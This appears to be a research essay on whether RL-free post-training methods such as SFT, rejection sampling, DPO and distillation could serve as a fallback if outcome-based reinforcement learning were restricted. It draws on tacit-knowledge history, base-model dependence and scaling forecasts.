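In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser whose design had already been published. None of them succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact did not guarantee success.

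The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue from historical records and designers' recollections that nuclear weapons are similar. The physicists of the Manhattan Project thought that producing plutonium and enriched uranium would be the hard part. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

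If knowledge of how to design nuclear weapons exists mainly in people, it can be lost when they die. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work, because copying the old designs would not be enough.

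Scientists at the weapons laboratories also feared that their know-how was fading, and were recording it in an archive called the Knowledge Preservation Project (Los Angeles Times, 1995). Scientists at Los Alamos said that without the archive, the country might be unable to maintain its weapons or restart production in 10 or 20 years. That is a much slower decline than the faster estimates for shipyards suggest. It is also a guess by people with an interest in funding for their work, so if anything it is probably too short.

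One objection is that reinvention is easier than invention. A team that knows a thing is possible, has the old records, and can compare its results with a working example will avoid many dead ends. Fogbank is an example, since engineers did reconstruct the process and the result met its requirements. Better tools can also replace some of the old knowledge. When NNSA first considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000, it could not use computer models to show convincingly that the substitute would behave the same way, but by 2007 the models had improved enough to make a substitute realistic.

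History also has few clear examples of permanent loss. *Technically Lost*, by criticalmaas, discusses Étienne Fortier-Dubois's claim that very few technologies flourished and then disappeared without anyone recovering or equalling them, and that those few were quite marginal. This is a strong objection to the idea that technologies can be literally uninvented. It is a weaker objection to the idea that fallback methods stay usable only briefly, because a method that takes two years to recover could still be useless to a laboratory that needs a model within months.

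*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) suggests a third difficulty. It describes a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and argues that making disarmament hard to reverse requires dismantling the whole system, with the erosion of tacit knowledge only one part of that. Knowledge should therefore be easier to recover where the rest of the system is still running, as it would be for most fallback training methods as long as laboratories kept pretraining large models.

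### How well the comparison fits

The most important difference between these cases and model training is that code and data can be copied exactly. Fogbank's makers had no record of the impurity because they didn't know it was important. If a training dataset contained something equally important that nobody had noticed, such as a few thousand odd documents that happened to improve the model, a laboratory would still preserve it by keeping an exact copy of the dataset.

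This protection disappears once someone changes the data. A team reviving an old recipe for a new base model would probably clean the dataset with better filters, replace weak responses, and remove whatever looked like noise. Something similar happened at Y-12, where a modern process removed an impurity that the old one had left in. The archive would still help, because the team could compare models trained on the old and new data. That is far easier than comparing two industrial processes when one of the plants no longer exists.

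Continued pretraining would keep the clusters and most of the software in use, so the laboratory would avoid a construction delay like the one at the Y-12 plant, which set back the W76 schedule most. Trials on small models are also much faster than Fogbank trials. Fogbank's two years of relearning therefore look more like an upper estimate than a typical figure for a team with good archives.

Other differences favour a shorter shelf life. Staff at AI companies can change employers easily, and know-how that isn't in the archive leaves with them. If a fifth of a team left every year, 51% of its original members would remain after three years, so something only one person knew would have a 49% chance of being gone. If three people knew it and their departures were independent, the chance would be about 12%. Sharing helps much less if colleagues leave together to start or join another company.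 These numbers are illustrative, but departures could cause serious losses even if nobody who stayed forgot anything.

The submarine and weapons programmes also show that a skill can weaken even when people stay. Gusterson (2005) describes weapons scientists trying to train successors through simulated tests because they could no longer run real ones. The successors had to interpret decades-old test data, and even a new epoxy in an ageing weapon could make a design team nervous. Testing a fallback method only on small models might produce similar specialists, who know the theory and the software but have never had to rely on their own judgement in a full-size run.

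The pace of change in AI is probably the biggest reason for caution. The W76 programme had a fixed target, because the new Fogbank only had to match material from the 1980s. A fallback method has to work on a base model that didn't exist when its developers last used it. Benkard's finding that only part of a firm's experience carries over to the next aircraft is the closest parallel. Suppose that a laboratory keeps 95% of its experience each month and that 70% of it carries over to each new base model. After a year and two new base models, it would have

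$$0.95^{12} \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.26$$

of its useful experience left. If it forgot nothing at all, it would still have only 49%. The 70% is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher for a method as simple as supervised fine-tuning.

The industrial evidence supports a milder version of the premise that people lose know-how when they don't use it. A laboratory that left its fallback method unused for a year, but kept the team and archived everything, would probably lose little. After three or more years, with half the team gone, it should expect months of relearning and some unexpected problems, even with a complete archive. These estimates are inferred from factories and weapons plants, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly know-how fades for a training method. They also cover only what people forget. How much of the remaining knowledge still applies depends on how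 different the new base model is from the old one.

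## Dependence on the base model and on RL-trained teachers

Even a laboratory that retains all its knowledge of a fallback method will have to apply it to a base model that the method's developers never saw. The method may also need something the restriction forbids, since many of the best results without reinforcement learning (RL) come from copying a model that somebody trained with RL.

### Tokenisers, formats and prompts

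How well a recipe fits a base model depends partly on the model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and its chat format, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. If either changes, a laboratory can still reuse its plain-text data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because it can format and tokenise the text again. But if the tokeniser changes, the laboratory can't directly reuse a teacher's stored token probabilities, which refer to entries in the old vocabulary.

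The chat template and prompt can change a model's scores substantially without any training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template sharply lowered the scores of two base models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes a prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 19.4% over the default prompt. A team reviving an old recipe might therefore conclude that it no longer works when the template is at fault, or credit it with a gain that came from the prompt.

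### The same data on two generations of Qwen

Adjusting for what the base model already knows is harder. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same 817 worked solutions to hard mathematics problems. The models came from successive generations, and the newer one had been pretrained on better data, especially for mathematics and code.

| Model before fine-tuning | AIME 2024 after SFT | MATH-500 after SFT |
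|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 10.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% | 94.8% |

The newer model had scored 16.5% and 79.4% before this training. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model already had the necessary knowledge and a few hundred good examples were enough to show it how to use that knowledge. On this view, SFT data mostly draws out abilities that came from pretraining, so the result depends heavily on the base model.

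The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining. Both models had already been post-trained, possibly in different ways. The data also suited the newer model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, better, because the researchers discarded problems that another Qwen2.5 model could solve in a few attempts and used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself to generate some of the solutions.

A laboratory returning to its fallback method would face the opposite situation, with old data and a newer model. The results in *LIMO* are fairly encouraging for that case, since the same examples produced far better results with the better base model. The main risk is that the old questions will be too easy for the newer model. In another of the paper's experiments, a model trained on 500 problems from past AIME competitions scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points higher than when it was trained on 500 easy problems,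 even though DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions to both sets.

### A small amount of text late in pretraining

OLMo is a family of open models whose developers publish intermediate versions, so researchers can follow one model through its training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. The model was first trained on 3,896 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and then entered mid-training, a shorter stage with carefully selected and task-focused text. The researchers compared the version from the end of the first stage with one trained on another 5 billion tokens. Accuracy on synthetic arithmetic problems rose from 2.5% to 13.5% with only about 0.13% more text.

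The two versions also responded differently to identical training. The researchers stored answers from each version, gave each answer a random reward, and trained both versions on the same answers and rewards, with 16 runs for each combination. On answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. On answers from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. This was formally RL, but it resembles fine-tuning on an archived dataset because the answers were fixed in advance. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern across checkpoints with SFT.

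A base model's score before RL is a poor guide to how it will respond to RL. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs under the same RL with correct rewards. A laboratory that replaced its base model with one that had the same benchmark results could therefore get a very different finished model from the same recipe.

However, the effect of late pretraining text was irregular. Across twelve checkpoints from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. The results therefore support testing a recipe on each new base model much more than predicting the outcome from how much reasoning text the model was trained on.

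### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

A better base model can produce a worse finished model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, choosing the best learning rate for each. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after SFT on an instruction-following dataset it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which rates responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and question-answering tests. It performed roughly as well as a model with half as much pretraining.

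Springer and colleagues explain this with a simple linear network that learns features of its data one at a time, strongest first. They treat post-training as random noise of size $\gamma$ added to the network's parameters. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ removes $\sigma^2$ from the error, but it also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds about $2d\gamma^2\sigma$, where $d$ is the network's width. The net change in error is then about

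$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a strong feature with $\sigma = 2$ lowers the error by 3, while a weak one with $\sigma = 0.2$ raises it by 0.06. Long pretraining keeps adding weak features, so at some point further pretraining makes the noisy model worse.

Fine-tuning is less random than noise, but the researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned small models of 15 to 90 million parameters. A lower learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model also learned less from the new data. A laboratory that revives an old recipe on a model with much more pretraining will probably need to search for a new learning rate, and it may not find one that avoids this trade-off.

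This probably matters less for the largest models. The effect in OLMo-1B appeared after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, and the researchers did not see it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so Meta's training compute figure for Llama 3 405B implies about 39 tokens per parameter. If that ratio determines when the effect appears, which the paper doesn't establish, a model like Llama 3 405B is far below the threshold. Springer and colleagues also left RL to future work. Long pretraining might make RL harder too, in which case it would not widen the gap between the fallback and what it replaces.

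### Gains from random rewards

The best-known evidence that post-training depends on the model family comes from RL. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that had little or no connection to whether an answer was right. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, reports that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

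The result is odd because random rewards should not push the model in any direction on average, just as rejection sampling does not on questions the model always answers correctly. Something other than the reward must be improving its answers.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. *Spurious Rewards* points to GRPO's cap on each update, which can favour whatever the model was already likely to do. Qwen was already likely to reason in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics. The second is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B managed 3.8%. The third is that a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident.

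*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the second explanation, arguing that its own training problems do not appear among Qwen's listed sources. That doesn't settle whether Qwen had seen the test problems. Mao and colleagues offer better evidence. They got gains on newly generated problems, so memorised answers cannot explain all of the gains. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the competing studies used different prompts, settings and models.

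The range of training prompts also seems to matter. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue that random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics prompts can strengthen answers the model already favours, while random rewards on a broad set make its output less certain and damage its abilities.

These experiments concern RL-free methods only indirectly. *LIMO* and Springer and colleagues' work test SFT itself, so they are better evidence about a fallback. The random-reward results are still a reason for caution about published recipes, including RL-free ones, because so many researchers develop them on Qwen models. A method might look effective mainly because Qwen would have improved under almost any training. A laboratory with its own base model should treat such a result as a reason to try the method, but should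 test it on that model before calling it ready.

### What a model can't learn from its own attempts

Some methods work only if the base model already succeeds occasionally, because training needs successes to reinforce. Clay and colleagues tested this with RL by rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

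Rejection sampling has the same limitation. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 90% for $p = 3.5\%$ but only 27% for $p = 0.5\%$. When every attempt fails, the developer has nothing to fine-tune on for that question. A better base model will answer some of these questions correctly at least once, so rejection sampling may become more effective with each generation of base models.

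SFT on text from elsewhere can get around the problem. Clay and colleagues used it to put the quotation into models beforehand, and RL then worked quickly. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction in more general terms. Training on supplied examples can bring useful behaviour within a model's reach, while training on the model's own attempts often improves behaviour it can already produce. (They also note that RL with stronger guidance can do some of the first, and Clay and colleagues argue that partial credit for intermediate steps lets a model learn behaviour it almost never showed before.)

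Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show how this can affect the choice of SFT data. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles written in an unfamiliar notation: working forwards, which suits puzzles where the result is unknown, and working backwards, which suits those where the starting value is unknown. After SFT on both, the model picked a method at random and solved about 80% of the short puzzles. RL on longer puzzles taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and accuracy rose to at least 95%. When SFT had taught only one method, accuracy stalled at 50% to 60% during RL, and the researchers never saw the model invent the other.

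A developer without RL would have to use the training data to teach a model which method suits each kind of puzzle, by showing each kind only with its best method. This would probably work for the short puzzles, since models that could use only one method solved nearly all the puzzles it suited. But somebody has to know in advance which method is best, which is easy for these puzzles and much harder for a week-long programming project. A model already trained with RL can demonstrate the best method in its own solutions, which is one reason developers like to use such models as teachers.

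### How much the best results owe to RL-trained teachers

Small models distilled from R1 did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly with RL. Results from other groups at 32 billion parameters are consistent with this. The RL runs below started from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and the SFT runs started from its instruction-tuned version, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

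| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| RL, DeepSeek's run | 47 |
| RL, the DAPO team's run | 50 |
| SFT on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions (NuminaMath) | 6.5 |
| SFT on 114,000 solutions written by R1 (OpenThoughts) | 50.2 |
| SFT on the 817 LIMO examples | 57.1 |

SFT matches RL here if the data came at least partly from R1. SFT on the ordinary worked solutions left the model 10 points below where it had started. The two datasets also differed in other ways, and Ye and colleagues blame the poor result on uncurated reasoning. But a gap of more than 40 points between datasets of about the same size is too large to dismiss.

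The LIMO examples also depend on RL in a less visible way. Some solutions were official or written by human experts, and others came from R1 and a model distilled from it. The researchers also used both models to find questions that were hard enough, and they kept generated solutions only if the final answer was right. The strictest wording of a restriction forbids selecting data by task outcome, so a laboratory bound by it could not build this dataset even if it were allowed to use R1.

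On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, depends even more on the teacher. The student is compared with the teacher at every token, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 comparisons to learn from, instead of the single reward it would get from outcome-based RL. The method doesn't need a checker to grade the result, so a rule about task outcomes might permit it, but a rule against repeated cycles of sampling and updating would not. The teacher must be available throughout the run and normally must share the student's vocabulary.

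### Three ways a restriction could treat teachers

If a restriction stopped new outcome-based RL but let developers use any existing model as a teacher, a laboratory could distill its own last RL-trained model into a new base model, and the fallback's capability gap might be small at first. The laboratory would be less able to distill a competitor's model. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly so that it could keep monitoring that reasoning, but also to prevent distillation. Laboratories without a strong RL-trained model of their own would depend on openly released ones.

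The second possibility is a rule that developers may use only teachers trained before a cut-off date. This would change little at first, but over the years the teacher would fall behind, as an unused method would. Its training data would not cover new programming tools, it would fail at tasks people had come to care about, and a new tokeniser would make its token probabilities hard to use. The laboratory could still sample many attempts at a difficult task from it. A teacher that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but somebody would have to pick out the successes, which is again selection by outcome.

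Much would depend on whether such a date applied to the teacher's training or to its outputs. If it applied to the training, a laboratory should keep the teacher's parameters so that it could generate new examples for any later base model. If it applied to the outputs, the laboratory could use only the text it had already stored. Another question is whether a student may itself be used as a teacher. A model that learned by SFT from an old teacher has not itself been trained with RL, and a chain of such students could pass on the original teacher's habits indefinitely.

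Under a complete ban on RL-trained teachers, the remaining sources would be people, pretraining text and the model's own attempts. *LIMA* (2023), which got competitive results from SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, reported that constructing them took great mental effort and was hard to scale up. The resulting model was less robust than commercial ones. If a good worked solution takes an expert three hours and a working year has 1,800 hours, datasets of the sizes mentioned above would require:

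| Examples | Comparable dataset | Working years |
|---|---|---|
| 817 | LIMO | 1.4 |
| 114,000 | OpenThoughts | 190 |
| 800,000 | DeepSeek's data for R1's students | 1,300 |

Three hours is a guess, and it is far too low for a long software project, but a laboratory could afford to commission the set in the first row now. Nobody seems to have shown that 817 examples written entirely by people would work as well. In *LIMO*, models trained on the best-organised and most carefully checked solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME than models trained on the weakest, and people rarely write down every doubt and correction as reasoning models do.

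Better base models might make up part of the loss. Pachocki reports that as pretraining improves, OpenAI's models become much smarter even without reasoning in words. But those models also went through RL, so it is unclear how much a laboratory would gain from better pretraining without RL. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because many of the experts hired to write solutions would consult an AI assistant, and most current assistants were trained with RL.

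### Are base models free of RL?

All of this assumes that the base model contains nothing from RL, which is doubtful for many current models. Developers often add synthetic text, written by another language model, to pretraining data. If that model learned to reason through RL, the new base model picks up some of its reasoning before post-training begins. SFT on human examples might then work well partly because the base model was already trained on millions of pages written by an RL-trained model. The arithmetic in OLMo's mid-training shows how strongly a small amount of well-chosen text can affect later training, whoever wrote it.

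A developer can avoid using such text deliberately. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text and chose to leave out synthetic data. But the sources include web pages and public code, so the data probably still contains some model-written text. If only 1% of the total were model-written, that would be 300 billion tokens. By comparison, the LIMO dataset contains at most about 13 million tokens, assuming every example is as long as the training allowed.

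Researchers have also begun to use RL during pretraining. In one approach, the model writes a short chain of reasoning before predicting the next word of an ordinary document, and earns a reward if the reasoning made the actual word more likely. A rule about task outcomes might not cover this, because no checker marks a final answer. But the model still acts, receives a reward and is updated on it, so a base model trained this way could hardly count as RL-free.

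A rule requiring a completely RL-free model would therefore have to specify which sources of pretraining text are allowed. The safest source would be text from before RL-trained assistants became common, but this would exclude everything people have written since. A more practical rule might forbid deliberate use of RL-trained models' output and tolerate the traces of it in public text. The fallback would then still depend partly on RL, to a degree that would be hard to measure.

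### Methods that have to be in the base model already

The fallback methods that improve conduct through pretraining depend most directly on the base model, since they are part of how a developer makes it. A developer can remove harmful text, rewrite it, or add text that describes well-behaved AI. The developer can also label each passage as good or bad during pretraining, then prompt the model for good text when people use it. A model trained this way still learns what bad conduct looks like, which it may need to recognise it.

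In the most relevant test so far, Tice and colleagues sharply reduced misalignment scores by adding documents about well-behaved AI. A laboratory would still need SFT or another method to teach problem-solving.

Some pretraining methods also depend on teachers. In one proposed method, the model continues a document, a strong post-trained model judges the continuations for quality, safety and accuracy, and RL trains the model to favour the better ones. This moves safety training to an earlier stage, but a restriction might well forbid it because it uses both a teacher and a reward loop.

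A laboratory can't apply any of these methods to a finished base model without further pretraining, which adds lead time. The extra training might be short. Five billion tokens were enough to change how OLMo responded to later training, and a good set of documents about AI conduct might also work if added near the end of pretraining. But OLMo's extra text concerned knowledge and skills, and conduct may be harder to change. A developer that wants to rely on this kind of fallback would do better to include the text in every new base model, even those it still plans to train with RL.

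## Whether small-scale results predict performance at frontier scale

Few laboratories would train a frontier model just to test a fallback method. Most would try the method on small models, or in a short run, and extrapolate. Developers do this before every large training run, but they have far more practice with pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) than with the methods that would remain if outcome-based RL were restricted.

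### Forecasting pretraining

Developers forecast pretraining with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and the amount of training data. The most common one is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}},$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters and $d$ the number of training tokens. The developer trains models of several small sizes, fits the other five constants to their losses, and reads off the expected loss of a much larger model. Meta chose the pretraining data for Llama 3 in a similar way. It trained several small models on each candidate mixture, predicted how a large model would do, and then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture as a check.

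Small runs can be misleading if they are poorly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings (such as the learning rate) at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

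A fallback method that does badly on a small model may just have the wrong settings, and a laboratory that tried only a few settings might wrongly reject it. More tuning would fix that but not every problem. Lourie and colleagues varied the model and kept the data fixed, and they expect research on data to need different techniques. Most of the open questions about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) concern data.

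A good forecast of the loss may also be of little use for predicting performance on useful tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. The results also depended on details of the experimental set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's.

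The 39% figure may be too pessimistic for a careful developer, because the analysis reused other people's experiments and can miss trends when the models cover too narrow a range of losses. The figure covers only pretraining. Forecasting a fallback's performance requires predicting both the base model's abilities and what post-training will add to them, and nobody seems to have counted how often forecasts of post-training gains succeed.

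### Forecasting RL, and methods that change places

RL now has a forecasting method of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, including one run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. They measured how often the model solved mathematics problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted this pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

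$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the upper limit the pass rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The best method in a short run may be the worse one in a long run, because a method can improve quickly but have a low ceiling. Suppose methods X and Y both start at 30% and have $B = 2$. X has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. Y has a ceiling of 60% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

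| GPU-hours | Pass rate, X | Pass rate, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 33.0% |
| 2,000 | 46.0% | 39.2% |
| 4,000 | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| 16,000 | 49.9% | 59.0% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 60.0% |

A developer who compared the two methods after 2,000 GPU-hours would choose X, which is almost 7 points ahead at that stage. The curves cross at about 3,900 GPU-hours, and in a full-size run X would end up 10 points behind.

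Fitting the curve helps only if the run has gone far enough. While $C$ is well below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is approximately

$$R(C) - R_0 \approx (A-R_0)\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B,$$

so a low ceiling with a small $C_{\text{mid}}$ looks the same as a high ceiling with a large one. A third method with a ceiling of 45% and a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 2,120 would score 32.7% after 1,000 GPU-hours. Y would score 33.0% at that point, and nobody could tell from so small a difference that Y would end up 15 points higher.

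Khatri and colleagues saw reversals like this. Training on fewer problems per update gave better results early and worse ones later, as did limiting the model's output to about 14,000 tokens instead of 32,000. The rest of the recipe also affected comparisons. Replacing the loss function from *DAPO* with a newer one raised the ceiling by a large margin in their starting recipe, but the two gave similar ceilings in their final recipe. Their starting recipe also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which a shorter test would have missed.

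The prediction also depends on the formula. A power law (the usual choice for pretraining) fitted to the first half of the longest run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%.

These forecasts are good, but they cover a short range. Khatri and colleagues usually fitted a curve to the first half of a run and predicted the second half, extrapolating by a factor of about two. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that predictions up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics and more variable in programming and planning. Each curve also applies to only one model and one set of training data. A curve fitted to an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't give the ceiling of a larger one, and the 2025 study left laws that span model sizes to future work.

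### What is missing for a pipeline without RL

Nobody seems to have published curves like these for a complete pipeline of SFT, rejection sampling and direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a current base model. A forecast for this pipeline would need to cover the numbers of example responses, samples per prompt, preference pairs and training rounds, and how these all interact with the size of the base model.

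Part of the forecast for rejection sampling is easy to calculate. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an earlier family of models, measures the potential gain from rejection sampling as the difference between the best and the median reward among several samples. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the best reward is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the median with 10 samples, 2.04 with 30, and 2.51 with 100. Going from 10 samples to 100 therefore adds only about one standard deviation.

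That calculation covers only the samples, and the developer wants to know how well the model will perform after training. Fine-tuning may give the model only part of the improvement seen in the selected samples. The next round starts from a different model, whose answers may be less varied, leaving less to gain from selection. The reward model also scores some answers too highly, and picking the best of 100 samples selects such answers more often than picking the best of 10. The developer would have to measure all three effects, preferably at several model sizes.

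Without those measurements, the laboratory could make the same mistake as the developer who chose X. An SFT dataset of a few thousand examples might look best in a small trial because it quickly teaches a tidy answer format, even though a larger and more varied dataset would produce a better model after full training. The laboratory would discover this only after the restriction had taken effect.

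### Llama 3 as a full-size test

The best public evidence that doesn't depend on extrapolation is Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 at what was then frontier scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, annotators compared pairs of responses from different models and sometimes edited the better one. Meta trained a reward model on all the comparisons it had collected. It then sampled several responses to each prompt from the latest model, typically 10 to 30, and kept the one the reward model rated highest. Meta used these responses for SFT, along with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-written data. It then applied DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, because these came from models similar to the one being trained. Meta also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings.

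The finished model was competitive with the best of its time:

| Test | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 88.5 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Tool use (Nexus) | 58.7 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

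This shows that a pipeline with no online RL can run stably on a model of 405 billion parameters and produce a good general assistant. It doesn't show how that assistant would compare with one trained by large-scale outcome-based RL, because all four models came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Meta also found a failure that results from its smaller models would not have predicted. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when Meta trained them on programming data from a larger, more capable model. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own output didn't help and could even make it worse. Size alone may not explain the difference, because only the smaller models were trained on data from a more capable model. But a developer with the strongest model in the world would have the same problem as the 405B team, since no better model would be available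 to generate its training data.

Meta addressed this by checking the generated programs. The model wrote a program and tests for it, ran them, and received any errors so that it could revise the program or the tests. Meta kept only the dialogues that eventually passed every check, about a million. Roughly 20% of the programs were wrong at first and then corrected by the model, so the data also included examples of recovering from mistakes. But Meta was selecting training data by task outcome, which the strictest wording of a restriction would forbid. Without that selection, the largest model would have had to rely more on data written or judged by people.

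Stricter filtering can also lower performance. When Meta kept only programming responses that an earlier Llama 3 model had given full marks for correctness and style, benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed too many hard problems. Meta had to revise some of the hardest responses until they passed. A team that knew the final filter but not why Meta had rewritten some responses could easily repeat the mistake.

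### From short answers to agents

Llama 3 is much weaker evidence about agents that work for hours, because the final responses in its SFT data averaged 310 tokens. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens, or about 3,000 times as many, on software tasks that take a person around an hour and a half.

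Meta trained Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine and a Python interpreter, including on tasks that needed several steps. It did not use rejection sampling for this because it saw no gain on its tool-use benchmarks. Instead, annotators compared two candidate messages at each step and made edits if both were bad. This is practical for a task with five messages, but for one with 500, an annotator would need to understand a long piece of technical work before judging each step, and the harm from a bad early decision might appear only at the end.

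Long tasks also magnify differences that short tests barely register. Suppose one fallback method produces an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and another produces one that does so 99.8% of the time. If any mistake ruins the task, their success rates are:

| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.8% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 82% | 96% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 37% |

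Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so their success rates need not fall this fast. But then post-training also has to teach agents to repair mistakes, and demonstrations that contain no mistakes don't teach this. Meta's corrected programs suggest that SFT can teach some of it if the developer has a reliable checker. It is an open question whether this would be enough for a day of unsupervised work, and a benchmark of short programming problems can't show whether it would.

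### DPO against PPO

Meta also tested PPO, the older standard RL algorithm, for Llama 3. It found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. But two academic comparisons from 2024, by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues, found that well-tuned PPO did better than DPO on much smaller models. Ivison and colleagues also found that better preference data mattered more than the choice of algorithm.

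Too many other things differed between these results to conclude that the ranking reverses with scale. Meta collected new comparisons in every round, which keeps DPO's data close to what the model currently writes, while academic groups usually train on a fixed public dataset. PPO is also hard to tune on a model with 405 billion parameters. The results do show that neither algorithm always performs better, and that a small trial of DPO on old data could underestimate how well it would perform with fresh data. All of these comparisons concern learning from preferences, so they are of historical interest and are not evidence about the outcome-based RL that developers use now.

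Meta had to make two changes to DPO to keep it stable. One was to leave formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a message, out of the loss. Both responses in a pair contain the same formatting tokens, so the loss would otherwise push their probability up in the better response and down in the worse one. Meta suspected that this conflict was why some models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly.

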